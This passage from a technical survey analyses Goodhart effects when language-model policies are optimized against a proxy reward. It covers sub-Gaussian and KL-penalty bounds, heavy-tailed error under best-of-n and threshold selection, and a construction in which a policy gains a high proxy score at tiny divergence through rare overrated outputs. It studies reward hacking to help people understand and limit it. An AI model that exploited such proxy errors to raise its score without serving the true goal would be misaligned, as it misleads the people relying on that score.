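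The same argument appeared earlier in statistics, as a way to measure how much researchers mislead themselves by looking at their data before deciding what to report. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who could report any of $m$ estimates $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$, each with a sub-Gaussian sampling error. The analyst looks at the data and reports number $T$. If $\mu_T$ is the true value of the reported quantity, then

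$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\, I(T; \phi)},$$

where the mutual information $I(T;\phi)$ measures, in nats, how strongly the choice depends on the estimates. The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each possible choice and averages the results.

An analyst who chooses an estimate in advance uses no information and has no bias. One who picks the largest of 100 independent normal estimates of the same quantity uses $\ln 100$ nats, which gives a bound of $3.03\sigma$ on the bias. Picking at random from the top ten lowers the bound to $2.15\sigma$. The bound can be far too high. If the analyst uses the noise in one estimate to choose which of several other independent estimates to report, the mutual information can be large even though the bias is zero.

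When the estimates differ in accuracy, Russo and Zou replace $\sigma$ with the root mean square of the parameters of the estimates that the analyst reports. In titotal's charity simulation, this value is 193, close to the speculative programs' $\sigma$ of 200, because uncorrected ranking nearly always chose one of them.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies the inequality to proxy scores. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_U$, no algorithm, including reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, can raise the expected score by more than $\sigma_U\sqrt{2D}$. This explains why the proxy scores measured by Gao and colleagues grew no faster than roughly $\sqrt{D}$. Mroueh also quotes a textbook lemma that gives the converse, that if no policy exceeds the square-root bound, the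 variable must satisfy the sub-Gaussian definition for every positive $\lambda$. The bound therefore holds for the error exactly when the error's upper tail is sub-Gaussian.

For somewhat heavier tails, including exponential ones, a second parameter $c$ adds a linear term, and the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2D} + cD$. An exponential error with mean $b$, measured from that mean, has $\sigma = c = b$. For best-of-100, the bound is $6.3b$, and the exact value is $4.2b$ if all options are equally good. At large divergences the linear term dominates, so doubling the divergence nearly doubles the possible overestimate. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed variable, a limit on the divergence limits the mean, and the increase in the mean vanishes as the divergence goes to zero, but their result gives no rate. With a heavy-tailed error, the moment generating function is infinite for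 every positive $\lambda$, and there is no such bound.

Mroueh also derives an upper limit on how much *true* reward a KL-penalized policy can gain, assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for $V$. The limit is the square-root term minus a term proportional to that divergence. Mroueh presents this as an explanation of the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues found. The explanation is weak because it assumes the growing overestimate, and a low limit on gains does not show what the policy actually achieves.

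### Bounded errors in weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimize a language model system against a score in several ways. They can train its weights, select among its outputs, or repeatedly revise a prompt that it uses for all later inputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the three and gives one bound for all of them. If the error always lies in an interval of width $M$, the average overestimate changes by at most

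$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

between the original system and the optimized one. This is the square-root bound with $\sigma = M/2$. Wahi derives it from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can move between options at a given divergence.

To use the bound, developers must control the divergence between the distributions of outputs. When they change prompts, they more often limit the number of edits or the length of the text. These limits don't control the divergence, since a single added line can change behavior substantially.

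The bound also becomes uninformative after little optimization. If $U$ and $V$ both run from 0 to 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so $M = 2$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2D}$. The largest possible overestimate is 1, and the bound exceeds this once $D$ passes half a nat. For a proxy that is correct on average before optimization, the bound is useless for best-of-$n$ from $n = 4$ onward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound, under which a reward that runs from 0 to $R_{\max}$ can gain at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{D/2}$. This bound stops being informative at $n = 20$.

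Greater divergence does not always mean greater overestimation. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of zero, where the proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. The average overestimate starts at 0.33. A policy with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a divergence of 0.28 nats from the starting policy and lowers the overestimate to 0.15. Another policy has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the overestimate to 0.40, because it moves probability toward the second output. This increase is about 80% of the maximum the bound allows at that divergence.

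### When a KL penalty gives a guarantee

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality also shows exactly which errors a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ protects against. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le \beta D + \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{X/\beta}\right].$$

If $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}] \le 1$, the last term is zero or negative. Subtracting the error from the proxy then gives

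$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta D$$

for every policy $\pi$. The right-hand side is the objective that RLHF maximizes. Under this error model, training therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for true utility. The condition is also necessary. If the expectation exceeds 1 and is finite, the policy that reweights the reference distribution by $e^{X/\beta}$ has true utility below the penalized objective.

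Every term in the expectation is positive, so an option with reference probability $p$ must satisfy $p\, e^{X/\beta} \le 1$, or $X \le \beta \ln(1/p)$. This limit equals the penalty for always producing that option. The proxy may therefore overrate rare options more than common ones, but the limit grows only logarithmically in $1/p$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the proxy may overrate an option by 1 point only if the reference policy produces it at most about once in 22,000 responses. The condition does not limit how much the proxy may underrate an option.

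In the example with outputs $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the condition holds once $\beta$ is at least about 0.063. At that strength, a policy that always produces the overrated $z_3$ has a penalized value of 0.394, just under its true utility of 0.40. The optimal policy has a penalized value of 0.58 and an expected true utility of 0.85. The guarantee is correct but weak, since the reference policy already had an expected true utility of 0.74.

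An error with mean zero never satisfies the condition unless it is zero everywhere, because $e^{x}$ is at least $1 + x$, with equality only at zero. If the error is sub-Gaussian, subtracting a constant from $U$ repairs this:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta D - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The constant lowers the guaranteed minimum but doesn't change which policy is best. In the earlier normal example at 4 nats, where $\beta$ is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$, half the actual expected $V$ of 2.

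*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) interprets the penalty as a game. After the agent chooses a policy, an imagined adversary subtracts a function $\Delta$ from the reward to make the policy do as badly as possible. For a KL penalty, the adversary may use any $\Delta$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta/\beta}] \le 1$, and the penalized objective is the policy's expected reward under the worst such $\Delta$. The condition on $X$ therefore means that $V$ is one of the reward functions the adversary could produce from $U$.

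The most damaging choice for the adversary is $\Delta = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, which subtracts the most reward from the options whose probability the policy has raised most. Against the optimal policy, this leaves every option with the same reward. In the three-output example with $\beta = 0.063$, the adversary gives each output a reward of 0.58, though their actual values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The guarantee is low because it must also hold in that case.

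Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward function into a penalty. To do this, developers would have to choose $\beta$ based on what they know about the error. But Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target that does not depend on the error. The expectation is also hard to estimate. A single option with a one-in-a-million probability can push it above 1, and a test on a few thousand responses would almost certainly miss that option.

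### From limited overestimation to higher true utility

Optimization can steadily lower true utility even when overestimation is bounded. Suppose $X$ is standard normal and $V = -X/2$. Then $U = X/2$, so every increase in expected $U$ comes with an equal decrease in expected $V$. The error is sub-Gaussian and the square-root bound holds throughout, yet optimization lowers true utility without limit.

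Kwa and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that expected $V$ under the optimal KL-penalized policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution.

The reason is that the exponential of a sum is a product. The optimal policy reweights the reference distribution by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ have independent densities $p_V$ and $p_X$ under the reference policy, their joint density under the optimal policy is

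$$p^*(v, x) = \frac{p_V(v)\, e^{v/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{V/\beta}]} \cdot \frac{p_X(x)\, e^{x/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}]}.$$

The first factor is the distribution of true utility that developers would get by optimizing $V$ directly with the same $\beta$, and it does not involve $X$. As $\beta$ falls, expected $V$ rises toward the upper limit of $V$, or without bound if there is none. The last step of the proof by Kwa and colleagues assumes the limit it is supposed to establish, but the factorization provides a proof whenever both expectations in the denominators are finite.

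The error still uses up some of the divergence, because the total is the sum of a part from $V$ and a part from $X$. When both are normal with equal variances, half of the divergence goes into raising the error. Developers who fix the divergence instead of $\beta$ therefore get less true utility from a noisier proxy.

The denominators are finite only when the moment generating functions of $V$ and $X$ are both finite at $1/\beta$. A sub-Gaussian error meets this condition for every $\beta$, since $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}] \le e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. An exponential error with mean $b$ meets it only for $\beta > b$. If $\beta \le b$, there is no optimal policy, because policies can make the penalized objective arbitrarily large.

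Theorem 4's definition of light tails includes exponential tails, so its limit needs a stronger assumption. Suppose $V$ is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 0.5. Expected $V$ is $1/\beta$, so it approaches its upper limit of 2 as $\beta$ falls to 0.5, while the expected error and the divergence grow without limit. The same thing happens when $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the mean error is 0.1. Expected $V$ then approaches about 0.90, which is also its limit under a threshold.

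Theorem 6 in Kwa and colleagues covers threshold selection. It assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit, and that the ratio $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Under these assumptions, the expected $V$ among the options with $U > t$ grows without limit as $t$ rises.

To see why, we can compare options worth less than some level $c$ with options worth more than $c + 1$. The worse options need an error of more than $t - c$ to pass, while an error of $t - c - 1$ is enough for the better ones. By the assumption, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one as $t$ grows. Among the options that pass, the ratio of those worth less than $c$ to those worth more than $c + 1$ therefore goes to zero. This holds for every $c$, so expected $V$ eventually passes any level.

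Normal errors satisfy the assumption. For exponential errors, the ratio is constant, so $V$ levels off. Sub-Gaussian errors do not always satisfy the assumption, because an error that takes only widely spaced values can have a very light tail and still have a ratio of 1 in the gaps.

Kwa and colleagues also ran best-of-$n$ on simulated data with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation was half that of $V$. The winner's true utility kept rising up to $n = 65{,}536$, the largest value they tried. But they acknowledge that the independence these theorems require seems to fail for real reward models.

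## Heavy-tailed error

If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, then as selection gets stronger, the highest-scoring options eventually become no better on average than random ones, even if the error is independent of true utility. Mild selection still helps, and the kind of heavy tail determines how much selection is worthwhile. Unless stated otherwise, $V$ and $X$ are independent below.

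### Kinds of heavy tail

A power-law tail has the form $\bar F(x) \approx c\,x^{-a}$ for large $x$, where $a$ is the tail index. Doubling $x$ divides the tail probability by $2^a$, however large $x$ already is. The Pareto distribution follows a power law exactly above some minimum value. Student's $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom looks roughly normal near its center but has a power-law tail with index $\nu$. A power-law variable has a finite variance only if $a > 2$.

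A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normal. Far enough out, its tail falls faster than any power law.

The Weibull distribution has the tail $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$, which is heavy if $\theta < 1$. An error $X$ is sub-Weibull if its tail is no heavier than this up to a constant, so that $P(|X| > x) \le 2e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$. Lognormal and power-law errors are not sub-Weibull for any $\theta$.

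| Distribution | Tail | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 100 | Exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | $x^{-3}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Lognormal | $P(Z > \ln x)$, $Z$ standard normal | 1 in 94 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 410 billion |
| Weibull | $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 1 in 24 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 54 trillion |
| Exponential | $e^{-x}$ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in $3 \times 10^{43}$ | 1 in $2 \times 10^{434}$ |

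Of the three heavy-tailed examples, the Pareto variable is the least likely to exceed 10 and the most likely to exceed 1,000. Ranking the three tails from a sample of a few hundred errors could therefore give the wrong order.

### Sums with one large term

Most results about heavy-tailed error assume a slightly stronger property. A distribution is subexponential if two independent draws from it satisfy

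$$\lim_{x \to \infty} \frac{P(X_1 + X_2 > x)}{P(X > x)} = 2.$$

For large $x$, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds $x$ is also about $2P(X > x)$. The sum therefore exceeds $x$ about as often as the larger draw alone does, so a large sum usually comes from one large draw. The Pareto, lognormal and Student's $t$ distributions are subexponential, as is the Weibull with $\theta < 1$. Many statisticians use "sub-exponential", with a hyphen, to mean nearly the opposite: tails no heavier than an exponential distribution's.

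Suppose two independent draws add up to 100. If they are standard normal, both are almost certainly within a few units of 50. If they are exponential, every split is equally likely. If they have the tail $x^{-3}$, one is usually close to 100 and the other is an ordinary value such as 1 or 2. With this tail, the sum could also exceed 100 because both draws exceed 50, but that is about 31,000 times less likely than either draw exceeding 100 by itself.

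The difference comes from the curvature of the log density. If $p$ is the density of one draw, the split into $x$ and $100 - x$ has likelihood proportional to $p(x)\,p(100 - x)$. When $\ln p$ curves downward, as it does for a normal variable, the even split is the most likely. When $\ln p$ is a straight line, all splits are equally likely. In a heavy tail $\ln p$ typically curves upward, which favors the most uneven splits.

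The proxy $U = V + X$ is a sum of two independent variables. When $U$ is extreme, nearly all of its value usually comes from whichever of $V$ and $X$ has the heavier tail.

### One choice under three kinds of error

Let $V$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and keep the options with $U > t$. An option with $V = 1$ needs an error above $t - 1$ to pass, and an option with $V = 0$ needs one above $t$. The share of good options among those that pass is therefore

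$$\frac{\bar F(t-1)}{\bar F(t-1) + \bar F(t)}.$$

| Threshold $t$ | Pareto error, tail $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$ | Exponential error, rate 1 | Standard normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

With exponential error, good options are $e$ times as likely to pass as bad ones once $t$ is at least 1, so the share stays at 0.73. With normal error, this ratio grows with $t$. With Pareto error, the ratio is $(t/(t-1))^3$, which shrinks toward 1 as $t$ increases.

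Under the Pareto error, the best threshold is $t = 2$, which keeps 56% of all options. At $t = 3$ only 8% pass, and these are already worse on average. The correlation between $U$ and $V$ does not reveal this problem, since it is 0.50 with the Pareto error and 0.45 with the other two.

The share never falls below one half. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix with an early version of the theorem below, proves that threshold selection is never worse than a random choice if $V$ and $X$ are independent. A better option needs a smaller error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The same argument applies to best-of-$n$ and to any other procedure that gives more weight to higher-scoring options.

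### When strong selection gains nothing

Theorem 5 in Kwa and colleagues generalizes the Pareto column. It has four conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential.
- $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail than $X$, meaning that $t^p\, \bar F_V(t) / \bar F_X(t) \to 0$ for some $p > 1$.

Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

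If the error can be negative, some light-tailed errors satisfy the limit that defines a subexponential distribution. The textbook definition that the proof relies on also requires $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t) \to 1$.

The fourth condition requires more than $X$ having a heavier tail than $V$. Suppose the error has the tail $x^{-3}$ and true utility has the lighter tail $v^{-3.5}$. At a threshold of $t = 10{,}000$, only about 1 in 100 of the surviving options scores above the threshold because of a high $V$. But the average $V$ of those options is 14,000, which raises the expected $V$ of all survivors to about 140. As $t$ grows, such options become rarer among the survivors, yet expected $V$ grows without limit, roughly as $\sqrt t$. Theorem 5 excludes this case by requiring the tail of $V$ to be lighter by more than one power of $t$.

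For the proof, Kwa and colleagues assume for convenience that $V$ has a density $f_V$. Selection multiplies this density by the chance of passing, $\bar F_X(t - v)$. Dividing by $\bar F_X(t)$ gives each value $v$ the relative weight

$$Q(v) = \frac{\bar F_X(t - v)}{\bar F_X(t)},$$

which is 1 at $v = 0$ and does not decrease as $v$ rises. The expected $V$ of the survivors is $\int v f_V(v) Q(v)\,dv$ divided by $\int f_V(v) Q(v)\,dv$. The proof shows that the numerator approaches $\mathbb{E}[V]$ and the denominator approaches 1.

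To do this, it splits the values of $V$ using a function $h(t)$ that grows without limit, but so slowly that $Q$ stays close to 1 between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$. For the tail $x^{-3}$, $h(t) = \sqrt t$ works. At $t = 10{,}000$, an option with $V = 100$ is only 3% more likely to pass than one with $V = 0$.

| Values of $V$ | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Below $-h(t)$ | Such values contribute little to the mean of $V$ to begin with, and selection gives them weights of at most 1. |
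| Between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$ | All weights are close to 1, so the distribution of $V$ barely changes. As $t$ grows, this region comes to contain almost all of the original distribution. |
| From $h(t)$ to $t - h(t)$ | An option passes only if $V$ and $X$ are both fairly large. A sum of this kind is very unlikely to get its size that way. |
| Above $t - h(t)$ | $V$ is large enough to pass almost without help from the error. The fourth condition makes this too rare to affect the mean. |

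In the last two regions, $V$ can be as large as $t$ or larger, so it is not enough for the probabilities to become small. The extra power of $t$ in the fourth condition compensates for these large values.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their best-of-$n$ simulations with heavy-tailed errors, drawing $V$ from either a normal distribution or a $t$ distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. With lognormal errors and with $t$ errors of 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, the winner's true utility first rose and then fell as $n$ grew. In five of the six combinations, it began to fall at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which paired the lightest of these errors with the heavier-tailed $V$, it peaked near the largest $n$ they tried, 65,536. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never clearly helped.

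### The slope of the log density

For bounded $V$, Gui and colleagues give one rule that covers light and heavy tails. Let $p$ be the density of the error, and let

$$\psi(x) = -\frac{d}{dx} \ln p(x)$$

be the rate at which its logarithm falls. If $\psi(x)$ approaches a limit $\lambda$ as $x$ grows, then the expected $V$ of an option with score $s$ approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}$$

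as $s$ grows, and so does the expected $V$ of the best-of-$n$ winner as $n$ grows.

| Limit $\lambda$ | Errors | Where expected $V$ ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | normal; density proportional to $e^{-\lvert x\rvert^\theta}$ with $\theta > 1$ | its maximum |
| Positive and finite | Laplace, logistic | a level between its mean and its maximum |
| Zero | Student's $t$, Pareto, lognormal; density proportional to $e^{-\lvert x\rvert^\theta}$ with $\theta < 1$ | its mean |

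A limit of zero means that the error is heavy-tailed.

The slope $\psi$ determines how much an extreme score changes the distribution of true utility $V$. If $V$ is one unit higher, the same score requires one less unit of error, which makes the score more likely by a factor of about $e^{\psi}$. As $\psi$ grows without limit, only the highest $V$ remains plausible. As $\psi$ goes to zero, every value of $V$ makes the score equally likely, so observing the score leaves the original distribution of $V$ unchanged.

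In the two-valued example, the log-odds that an option with a score of exactly $s$ has $V = 1$ equal the average of $\psi$ between $s - 1$ and $s$. This average is $s - \tfrac12$ for the normal error, 1 for the exponential error, and about $4/s$ for the Pareto error.

The rule also helps locate the peak. For a $t$ error, $\psi$ rises until the error reaches $\sqrt\nu$ times its scale and then falls, so the error acts like a light-tailed one at first. Gui and colleagues calculated the best $n$ for a two-valued $V$ and found 5 for $\nu = 1$, 11 for $\nu = 3$ and 22 to 24 for $\nu = 5$. Tripling the scale of the noise barely changed these values and mainly affected the size of the gain at the peak.

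Beyond the peak, the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/\nu}$. At $n = 512$ this factor is 0.08 for $\nu = 2.5$ but still 0.81 for $\nu = 30$.

A small heavy-tailed component is enough to produce the decline. Suppose a reward model has normal errors except on one output in a million, where the error has a power-law tail. The most extreme scores then come almost entirely from those rare outputs, and expected $V$ eventually returns to its mean as $n$ grows. But at $n = 1000$, the rare errors can change expected $V$ by at most 0.1% of its range. A best-of-$n$ curve that rises through the largest $n$ tested therefore doesn't rule out a later decline.

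### Simulations across error types

Gui and colleagues tested the rule in 162 simulated settings, one for each combination of nine kinds of error, three distributions of $V$ (uniform, two-valued and normal) and six correlations between $U$ and $V$, from 0.5 to 0.95. In each setting, they used 20,000 sets of candidates and varied $n$ up to 512. They counted a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to $n = 512$ excluded zero.

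These are the 54 cells with uniform $V$, six for each kind of error:

| Error | Prediction for large $n$ | Result up to $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | reaches the maximum | highest at $n = 512$ in all 6 |
| Laplace | levels off | level in 5, highest at $n = 512$ in 1 |
| $t$ with 30 degrees of freedom | returns to the mean | highest at $n = 512$ in all 6 |
| $t$ with 10 degrees of freedom | returns to the mean | no clear decline in any |
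| $t$ with 6, 4, 3 or 2.5 degrees of freedom | returns to the mean | declines in all 24 |
| Proportional to $V$ | outside the rule | highest at $n = 512$ in all 6 |

The results match the theory, but a practitioner who saw only the rows for 30 and 10 degrees of freedom would have no reason to expect trouble.

A higher correlation delays the decline and makes it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from $n = 12$ at a correlation of 0.5 to $n = 32$ at 0.95, and the drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of $V$. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at $n = 128$ and the drop was 0.02.

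With two-valued $V$, 28 of the 54 cells declined. With normal $V$, only 17 declined, and 31 were highest at $n = 512$. Normal $V$ has no maximum, so the slope rule does not apply, but Theorem 5 still implies an eventual return to the mean for every $t$ error under threshold selection.

### Negative correlation among top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study power-law errors through the correlation between $U$ and $V$ among the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by proxy score. For uniform $V$ and an error with tail index $a > 2$, they prove that this correlation is negative once $\alpha$ is small enough. In terms of the standard deviations of $V$ and $X$, it is approximately

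$$\rho_\alpha \approx -\frac{\sigma_V}{\sigma_X} \cdot \frac{\alpha^{1/a}}{a - 1}.$$

It goes to zero from below as selection gets stronger.

The two-valued example with Pareto error shows why value and score can be negatively correlated among top scorers. When an error with tail $x^{-3}$ exceeds a given level, it averages 1.5 times that level. Among options scoring above 10, those with $V = 0$ have errors above 10, so their scores average 15. Those with $V = 1$ need errors above only 9, so their scores average $1 + 13.5 = 14.5$. Worse options need a larger error to score above 10, and those that do exceed 10 by more on average. Even so, 58% of the options above 10 have $V = 1$, so the negative correlation does not make selection worse than chance. It does suggest that stricter selection will lose some of the gain.

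From a related theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer a rule of thumb that one should keep at least a fraction $\sigma_X / \sigma_V = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, they give a minimum of 49%. With 0.99, the minimum is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits look too strict. The theorem behind them describes very small errors, and it is about when the correlation turns negative, which is not the same as when expected $V$ peaks. Take uniform $V$ between 0 and 1, a Pareto error with tail index 3, and an overall correlation of 0.9. A direct calculation gives these values:

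| Options kept | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 12% | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.77 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.57 |

Here the best choice is to keep about the top 12%, and even the top 1% is slightly better than the top 49%.

If true utility $V$ also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on how the two tails compare. When $V$ has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among top scorers goes to 1, because nearly all extreme scores come from extreme true utility. When the error has the heavier tail, they state that the correlation becomes negative, but this holds only if the two tail indices differ by more than one. For indices of 3 for $V$ and 2.5 for the error, the constant in their formula has the opposite sign from the one they state, so the correlation is positive. When the error has the heavier tail, expected $V$ keeps growing in exactly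 the range where their claim fails.

Harm can also start much later than the rule of thumb implies. In one numerical example with tail indices of 6 for $V$ and 2.5 for the error, and a standard deviation ratio of 1/256, expected $V$ began to fall only when selection was narrowed to around the top one in four million.

They could not analyze lognormal error, but in their numerical calculations expected $V$ appeared to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. They warn that these results may be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because for the lognormal error they used, $\psi$ falls steadily once the error exceeds about 2.6. Since $V$ lies between 0 and 1, expected $V$ therefore falls as the score increases above 3.6, approaching its mean of 0.5.

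### Reasons to expect heavy-tailed error in a utility function

Many estimates of value are products. A charity evaluator might multiply the number of people reached by the size of the effect, its duration and other factors. If the factors have independent errors, the logarithms of those errors add, so by the central limit theorem the product of the errors is approximately lognormal. Suppose there are six factors, and the logarithm of each has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical factor is off by about 1.6 times. The product will then be at least 10 times too high about once in 33 estimates, and at least 100 times too high about once in 12,000. The error $U - V$ is proportional to $V$, though, so the theorems for errors that are independent of $V$ do not apply to it directly.

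Feedback is another source of heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a deployed algorithm changes the environment that produces its future data, and that feedback loops often generate power laws, for example in networks and markets. In their simulated recommender system, the difference between proxy and goal appeared heavy-tailed. They call the example suggestive but do not treat it as compelling evidence.

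*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 blog post, argues that reward is much more likely to be heavy-tailed in open-ended environments, especially when it depends on real-world outcomes. It cites hydrology and the sensor errors of navigating robots as areas where heavy tails are common. Financial returns are another example. But these examples do not establish that the error has a heavier tail than true utility, as the theorems require. One commenter on the post expected error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed to a similar degree, and concluded that without independence one can predict almost nothing.

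Many proxies are bounded. Human raters often use a fixed scale, and developers can clip a learned reward to an interval. Systems trained on Atari games, for instance, commonly receive score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. For a language model, the finite number of possible outputs also bounds the error. The reward models measured so far mostly appear light-tailed.

A bounded proxy guarantees a bounded overestimate only if true utility $V$ also has a lower bound. If a score cannot exceed 10 but a disaster is worth −1 million, the proxy overestimates a high-scoring disaster by about a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that in such a case the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of true utility. Because this error depends on $V$, it can do more harm than any error independent of $V$.

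Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developers clip its profits, so it has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping makes most sense when a proxy's extreme values are known to be mistakes. When they may be real, clipping removes overestimates but also makes the agent indifferent to differences among the outcomes that matter most.

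Heavy-tailed error seems most plausible for open-ended measures such as profit, engagement or estimated lives saved, and least plausible for ratings of outcomes that differ little in value.

### Bounded errors that behave as if heavy-tailed

Every real error has a maximum, but this gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose the Pareto error in the two-valued example can't exceed 1,000 but otherwise keeps its shape. The share of good options is still 0.58 at $t = 10$ and 0.51 at $t = 100$. It falls to a minimum of 0.502 near $t = 630$, then jumps to 1 above 1,000, because only an option with $V = 1$ can score that high. The bounded error is therefore harmless in the limit, but only about one option in 670 billion scores above 1,000. An optimizer that examines fewer options than that will rarely find one, and over most of its range the share of good options will decline as it does with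 an unbounded error.

If the maximum error is 10 instead, the share of good options never falls below 0.65 once $t$ is at least 2, and one option in 5,400 scores above 10. Best-of-$n$ with a few tens of thousands of samples would then reliably pick a good option.

A bounded error is thus effectively heavy-tailed if its largest values are much larger than the differences in $V$ between options and the optimizer stops well short of the selection strength at which the bound starts to matter. These conditions depend on the optimizer and the spread of true utility as well as on the error, so the same reward model can have an effectively heavy-tailed error in one use and not in another.

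## Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Best-of-$n$ can make an option at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A KL penalty sets no such limit, because it penalizes only the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any expected score at an arbitrarily small divergence by very rarely producing outputs whose scores are far too high. True utility barely improves at such a small divergence unless it is heavy-tailed too.

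### A high score for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, every target $M$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distribution whose mean exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference is below $\varepsilon$.

To construct one, we shift the proxy score $U$ so that its reference mean is zero, let $\bar F$ be its tail function, and pick $c > M$. For a high threshold $t$, we raise the probability of scores above $t$ from $\bar F(t)$ to $c/t$. We do this by multiplying the probabilities of all scores above $t$ by one common factor and those of all other scores by another, so that the total is still 1.

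This moves a probability of $c/t - \bar F(t)$ from below the threshold to above it. Scores above the threshold average more than $t$, and scores below it average less than zero, so the mean rises by more than

$$\left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right) t = c - t\,\bar F(t).$$

The last term goes to zero as $t$ grows, because the reference distribution has a finite mean. The gain is therefore at least $c$ in the limit.

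The divergence has one term for each side of the threshold:

$$D = \frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \left(1 - \frac{c}{t}\right) \ln \frac{1 - c/t}{1 - \bar F(t)}.$$

The second term is negative because scores below the threshold have become less likely. Once $t$ exceeds $c$, the first term is at most $\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. By the definition of a heavy tail, $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The divergence is then at most $\frac{c}{t} \cdot at = ac$. Since this holds for every positive $a$, the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

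The ratio $\ln(1/\bar F(t))/t$ is roughly the KL divergence, in nats, needed per point of expected score. It grows with $t$ for a normal tail, stays constant for an exponential tail, and falls to zero for a heavy tail.

For the tail $x^{-3}$ with $c = 10$, the construction gives these values:

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability above $t$ | New probability | Rise in the mean | Divergence (nats) |
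|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The mean rises by 15 instead of 10 because scores above $t$ average $1.5t$ under this tail. If the score were exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

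A real score has a maximum, which limits how small the KL divergence per point of average score gained can get, but this may not help much. If the score above could not exceed 10,000, raising its average by 10 would still require only about 0.02 nats.

### From scores to language models

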